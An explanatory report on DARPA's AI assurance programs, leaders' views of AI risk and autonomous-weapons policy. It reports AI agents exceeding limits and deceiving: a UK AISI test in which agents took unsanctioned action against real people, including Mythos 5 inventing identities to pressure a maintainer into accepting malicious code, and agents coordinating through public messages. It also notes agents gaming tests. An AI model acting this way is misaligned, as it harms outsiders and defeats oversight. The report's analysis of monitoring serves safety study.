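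Simulated people, or digital twins, can take part in thousands of trials, but they are useful only if they behave like real people. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, 2024), a paper from the company Aptima and Arizona State University, used preliminary simulations to compare how well different language models reproduced the way human trust rises and falls. If a digital twin trusts an assistant too readily, the cause may be the language model behind the twin rather than how soldiers behave.

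FoundSci was the least related to the convoy problem. DARPA's *FoundSci* describes an "autonomous scientist" that would form creative hypotheses, design experiments, and use its own uncertainty to decide what to learn next. An AI that can detect its own uncertainty would also be valuable to a commander. DARPA's page gives only the project's aims, not results.

### AI Quantified

A separate DARPA program, AI Quantified (AIQ), set out to give AI the kind of theory that bridge engineers have, which none of the three projects attempted. It seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes how the work is divided. Some teams develop theories that predict a model's outputs and put provable bounds on its performance. Kitware, a software company with a $3.7 million contract, builds tools to check those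 predictions on large datasets and full-scale models.

The checking matters because a proof applies to a real model only if its assumptions hold for that model. If a theory guarantees at most one error in a hundred and Kitware finds five, either the proof is wrong or the model doesn't meet its assumptions. A successful test would make the guarantee more credible without proving it.

The published result Kitware reported in December 2025 was a workshop paper on "evaluation cards". These record what developers claim about a system and the conditions that apply, as a kind of contract between developers and testers. The cards would make it harder to change a claim after seeing the test, but they would not guarantee performance. Kitware described only its own output, so the theory teams may have got further.

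### AI Forge

In June 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched AI Forge, a program of university research on AI for national security. They developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards agency. The White House had called for such a program, led by DARPA, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

The launch notice, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), set out 15 research challenges in three areas. Interpretability means making AI behavior understandable to the people responsible for it, control means keeping systems within the limits their operators set, and adversarial robustness means making systems withstand deliberate attack. DARPA planned to revisit the challenges every six months.

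In 2023, AI Forward asked individual researchers to brainstorm ideas. For AI Forge, DARPA instead brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies in January 2026 to agree on the challenges. University teams then propose ways to solve them. *Frontier AI for National Security*, a set of slides by the program manager, Marge (2026), shows the companies advising the program and universities getting access to computing and frontier models. Few universities could afford these themselves. Companies whose models researchers may study therefore helped choose the challenges.

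The accompanying research guide, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), shows that Turek's complaint about trial and error still applied. According to the guide, current benchmark results do not credibly predict how AI agents will perform in real use, and a capable agent may learn that it is being tested and game the result. Testing is therefore weaker evidence for such an agent than for Turek's bridge, which responds to a load the same way in a test as in real use.

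The forum that manages the research has opened. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information, and *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which operates the forum's online platform, lists 129 participating institutions. Riverside Research runs the application process. Each university can submit one proposal per cycle. Selected teams present at a "Pitch Day", and winners get 12 months to do the work. In the first cycle, a project's budget could not exceed $1.5 million, excluding computing.

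There is no clear sign yet that the forum has funded any research. The first cycle has closed, but GovSignals' page showed no active projects or published outcomes. The page is undated, so awards may have followed.

DARPA has already revised the challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine for the second cycle, down from 15, and includes a new fourth area, AI assurance. One aim of AI assurance is to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change.

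## What DARPA's leaders said about AI risk and assurance

In 2019, Highnam was already telling reporters about the problem behind AI Forge's new assurance area. Assurance means evidence that a system will behave as required under stated conditions. Which evidence is useful depends on what might go wrong, and DARPA's leaders had several dangers in mind.

DARPA's leaders also used "risk" approvingly, to mean the chance that research will fail. Tompkins spoke of a "high-risk, high-payoff mindset", and Winchell said that the agency's leaders check whether each program is risky enough. AI itself poses five kinds of danger. A system may make mistakes, an opponent may deliberately make it fail, or a rival country may build a better one. A system that works may also have unintended social effects or act in ways that nobody authorized.

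| | Mistakes | Deliberate attack | A rival's advance | Social effects | Machines acting on their own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | Main concern | – | Raised, with confidence in the US | Raised briefly | Dismissed in 2018 |
| Highnam | Main concern | Raised | – | Raised briefly | – |
| Turek | Main concern | Main concern | Raised | – | Raised in 2023 |
| Tompkins | – | – | Raised | Main concern | Left to policymakers |
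| Winchell | Raised | Raised | Main concern | – | Raised indirectly |

A dash means only that the official did not bring up the subject in these particular interviews and talks.

### Walker on fragile machines

Walker mostly worried about AI being unreliable. As acting director in June 2017, he said much of it was a black box that gave the right answer 90% of the time, and that in the other 10% "sometimes it really screws up", according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine* (2017). In March 2018 he called machine-learning systems "still very brittle", ExecutiveGov reported. He was less worried about China. American technology executives had said that China was racing ahead, and Walker replied that he would put US AI efforts "up against anybody", according to Roll Call's *DARPA Chief Touts Artificial Intelligence Efforts* (2018).

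Walker's best-known remarks on the dangers of AI came that December, in an interview with the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius. A blog post, pbokelly's *DARPA head on AI dangers* (2018), reproduces part of the newspaper's report. Walker called AI "a very fragile capability" and said that in the Defense Department "we don't see machines doing anything by themselves". He thought general AI was a long way off, even with the third wave, and the dangers of AI did not keep him up at night. According to Harvard Gazette's *Robots, exoskeletons, and invisible planes*, he had said at an earlier event that what kept him up at night was a man-made pathogen to which people have no resistance.

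Fragility is a good reason not to fear that a machine will pursue its own plan, but not a reason to worry less about mistakes, which become more dangerous as people rely on the machine for more. Walker's remark that machines do nothing by themselves was also too strong if taken literally. Five months later he praised Sea Hunter, a 132-foot autonomous ship that DARPA had developed and the Navy had sent from San Diego to Hawaii and back. He probably meant that machines did not choose what to do.

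### A test in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, documented a case in which AI agents made choices, at least about methods. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking skills, in which researchers ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

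AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This isn't a rate to expect in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. The runs were not independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. AISI could not say how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

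Walker's reason for not worrying in 2018 was that AI had little capacity to act independently, and that reason no longer holds. In a British test eight years later, an agent used deception without being told to, and AISI concluded that it did so in pursuit of its assigned task. The test can't prove Walker wrong, because he was talking about the Defense Department in 2018.

### Who makes the lethal decision

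In May 2019 a reporter asked Walker where the human would be once the military put weapons on autonomous systems. Walker said that the "lethal decision" should rest with a human being, though whether that person had to be on board was still an open question. He added that Sea Hunter had many uses that did not involve weapons, such as dealing with mines.

This is stricter than Defense Department policy. The department first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target.

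The Pentagon has three categories of autonomy in weapons. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the targets, which roughly matches what academics call a human "in the loop". An operator-supervised weapon can select targets itself while a person watches and can stop it, which puts the human "on the loop", as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains. A fully autonomous weapon needs no further human input once it is activated. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing where and when to release such a weapon, without deciding to strike a particular target. Walker's rule seems to exclude this, unless one human decision can cover targets that the person has never seen.

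Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for leaving the 2012 directive's ambiguities in place. It also objected that the directive allows sales abroad, which would end the United States' exclusive control of the weapons. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) repeats the complaint that "appropriate levels" has no clear definition. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive, defended it in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. But he thought Congress could usefully put the human role into law.

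A Defense Department official assured NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That promise goes further than the directive and is hard to reconcile with the department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Liang reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". This does not prove that it plans to use the models in such weapons, but it would have had less reason to fight over the safeguards if it were certain of keeping a human in the loop.

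A human in the loop can also fail. NOTUS reported that early in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The report doesn't establish that AI selected the school. Either way, a person's approval did little to protect against outdated data, as with the convoy.

The directive's 2023 wording may no longer be in force, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite it by early September. A Senate committee has proposed more specific rules that would let operators supervise and stop a weapon and have the military record how targets were selected. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that such weapons work against adaptive enemies, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving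 toward wider use of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials were working to set up the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before.

### Assured Autonomy

The 2023 directive calls for enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon. Walker had explained in 2019 that testing an autonomous system in the traditional way would take "almost an infinite number" of test points, because the system may face so many different situations. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program was looking for a way to avoid this problem.

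Highnam described the method to the Defense Writers Group. An ordinary control system, such as an aircraft's autopilot, follows fixed rules based on physics. Adding machine learning lets it cope with a wider range of conditions but makes its behavior harder to predict. The researchers therefore sought guarantees that would hold within a stated range of conditions, called an operating envelope. This envelope would be larger than the original system's but would not cover all conditions. Monitors built into the system would check its behavior.

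Suppose an uncrewed aircraft uses a camera and a trained neural network to stay on the center line of a runway. Its engineers might guarantee that it will stay within two meters of the line in daylight, on a dry surface and below a certain speed. A monitor would compare current conditions with those limits. If snow covered the line, the monitor could stop the aircraft or hand control to a simpler system. The engineers would no longer have to test every possible runway, but they would have to show that the guarantee holds within the limits and that the monitor detects when the aircraft is outside them. The second task may be harder, because the monitor has to recognize conditions its designers never saw.

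Highnam wanted AI systems in general to be able to assess themselves in the same way. A system should be able to report that it performs well in the conditions it was trained for, and that in other conditions "all bets are off". He compared a model in a new setting to a drug that doctors prescribe off-label, for a condition that regulators have not approved it to treat. The comparison is a good one because the drug may well work, but its trials tested something else, so the evidence is missing. Highnam added that AI lacked an established engineering practice, a complaint Turek later illustrated with a bridge, and that it was unclear how operators would notice a model's performance slipping or when they should retrain it.

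Highnam said that the hybrid systems had adapted to a wider range of conditions and behaved appropriately, and that the teams had published a lot. He gave no failure rates and did not say how much larger the envelope had become. His account supports the method for machines that operate under conditions engineers can measure, such as speed and light. It is much less clear what the envelope of a general-purpose AI agent would be.

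In the AISI test, Mythos 5 was working on a hacking problem, which it was good at, so a monitor that checks for unfamiliar conditions might have found nothing wrong. The limits that mattered were on what the agent could do and to whom. AISI noticed the problem only through general security monitoring, after the agent had acted. It is now adding finer controls on internet access and monitors that can flag or block an action as it happens. This approach is close to Highnam's idea of monitors "baked in" to a system, but it covers actions as well as conditions.

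### GARD

An operating envelope offers less protection against deliberate attack. A vision system that fails on one image in a million may be acceptable when the images arrive by chance, but not when an enemy can produce the image it fails on. DARPA's program on this problem was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD).

Turek told CSIS in March 2024 that GARD was developing defenses against two kinds of deception: interference with a sensor's data, and physical changes to an object that make AI misidentify it. A deceived system might mistake a tank for a school bus or, worse, a school bus for a tank. Robustness therefore matters to critics of autonomous weapons as well as to commanders, because a person can't exercise much judgment over a strike if the only information they have is wrong.

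GARD's researchers, some of them working with Google, created defensive algorithms and released open-source tools. DARPA also gave tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which can adapt them for military use. Turek wanted civilian users to have them too, because an adversary can attack American companies and infrastructure as well as the armed forces.

This is a more concrete outcome than Highnam could report for Assured Autonomy, because another office received something it could use. But it doesn't show how well the defenses work. Turek called them "state-of-the-art", which means better than the alternatives, and gave no figures for how often they stopped an attack. The program's name implies a guarantee, which is a much higher standard. A defense that stops every known attack may fail against a new one, and enemies can study open-source tools as easily as friendly engineers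 can.

### From an ethics panel to ELSI

DARPA had no ethics panel for AI research in 2019. Its biology office had a panel on ethics, law and scientific integrity for all its programs, in addition to the usual protections for human subjects. Highnam said DARPA was still working out what the AI equivalent should be. Walker said the agency was starting to "dip our toe in that water", and that a recent gathering of its AI researchers had spent two hours on ethics.

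Highnam doubted that AI should be a special case. He said it was awkward to single out one technology when people also misuse cars and guns, and he preferred to think of AI as computing systems. His argument works well for a tool that does what its user wants, but less well for an agent that deceives people without being asked to.

At a summit on the ethics of autonomous warfare in September 2023, Tompkins said that DARPA had begun considering ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) throughout a program's life, which she called "DevEthOps". According to the Global and National Security Institute's *Dr. Stefanie Tompkins, Director of DARPA, Speaks at USF* (2023), she had found that this sped up the work and led to "a better solution aligned with the commander's intent". She gave no example of a program that had changed as a result. The commander's intent is also a narrow test for ethics,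 because a weapon can do what its commander wants and still harm people it shouldn't.

The interviewer also asked whether autonomous warfare was a good thing, and where the human should end and the machine begin. Tompkins did not take a side, but replied that studying the implications helps DARPA inform the policymakers and government leaders who decide how to use the technology. Walker had been willing to say where the line should be. Tompkins's answer is more proper for the head of a research agency, but it doesn't address the objection that developing a weapon makes its use more likely. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill people, and therefore easier to go to war.

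In July 2024 Tompkins said policymakers needed help because they often lack information about a new technology and end up with "really extreme answers", such as simply living with it or banning it, when they need something more nuanced. DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024) described ELSI as a new initiative, though Tompkins had spoken of it as established practice ten months earlier.

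She also compared AI to ARPANET, the DARPA computer network that preceded the internet. Its builders foresaw a remarkable amount, including, she thought, online gaming, but they never imagined social media. The example supports thinking ahead but also shows its limits. An ELSI review in the 1970s might have prepared the government for computer games and missed the larger effect of social media. Reviewing a program only once, before it starts, is therefore not enough, which is a good argument for Tompkins's plan to keep reviewing it throughout its life.

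More information would settle only part of the dispute over autonomous weapons. Test results and failure records would show how often a weapon hits the wrong target, but whether a person must approve every strike is a moral and political choice. Through its ASIMOV program, DARPA is trying to provide such information by finding ways to measure the ethics of autonomous weapons. If it succeeds, policymakers could compare weapons using better evidence than their makers' assurances, but they would still have to decide what score is good enough. Another program, CODORD, concerns communication between people and AI about "deontic" reasoning, which means working out what rules require, permit or forbid. Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, listed CODORD among the agency's current AI work, according to AFCEA.

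### Agents and general AI

The danger that Walker dismissed in 2018 was back on DARPA's agenda by the end of 2024. It came up in an answer about hiring at an event for prospective contractors, rather than in a director's speech. The speaker, evidently the head of I2O, said AI was the area where the office was most short of program managers. The speaker added that DARPA was already good at applying AI to problems, and that the office most wanted people who could think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. The office wanted them to consider "Is the existential risk of AGI a thing or not a thing?" and how the country should defend itself against AGI and "agents run amok" (DARPA, 2024).

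These questions go well beyond brittle performance, though they were open questions raised in an answer about recruitment, which is not agency policy. The office still needed to hire people to think about the danger, which suggests it did not yet have much of a program on it. Turek had come close to the subject in 2023, when he warned about AI that misunderstands a goal.

Winchell has mostly talked about getting ahead of rivals. In April 2026 he told naval officers and faculty that DARPA was committed to helping "dominate future battlefields", according to DVIDS's *DARPA director addresses U.S. Naval War College, Naval Postgraduate School alumni* (2026). In a DARPA podcast about the agency's competition for AI that finds and repairs software flaws, he also called the old, insecure software that modern infrastructure runs on a problem "beyond human scale".

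*Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* (Zoldi, 2026) reports Winchell's most relevant remarks on assurance, made the next month. He wanted DARPA to work on what commercial AI companies cannot or will not do, including using formal methods, or mathematical proof, to verify how models behave. Three weeks earlier he had approved a program on security and consensus-making among groups of advanced AI agents. The AISI test that July gave an example of why this matters. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and did so.
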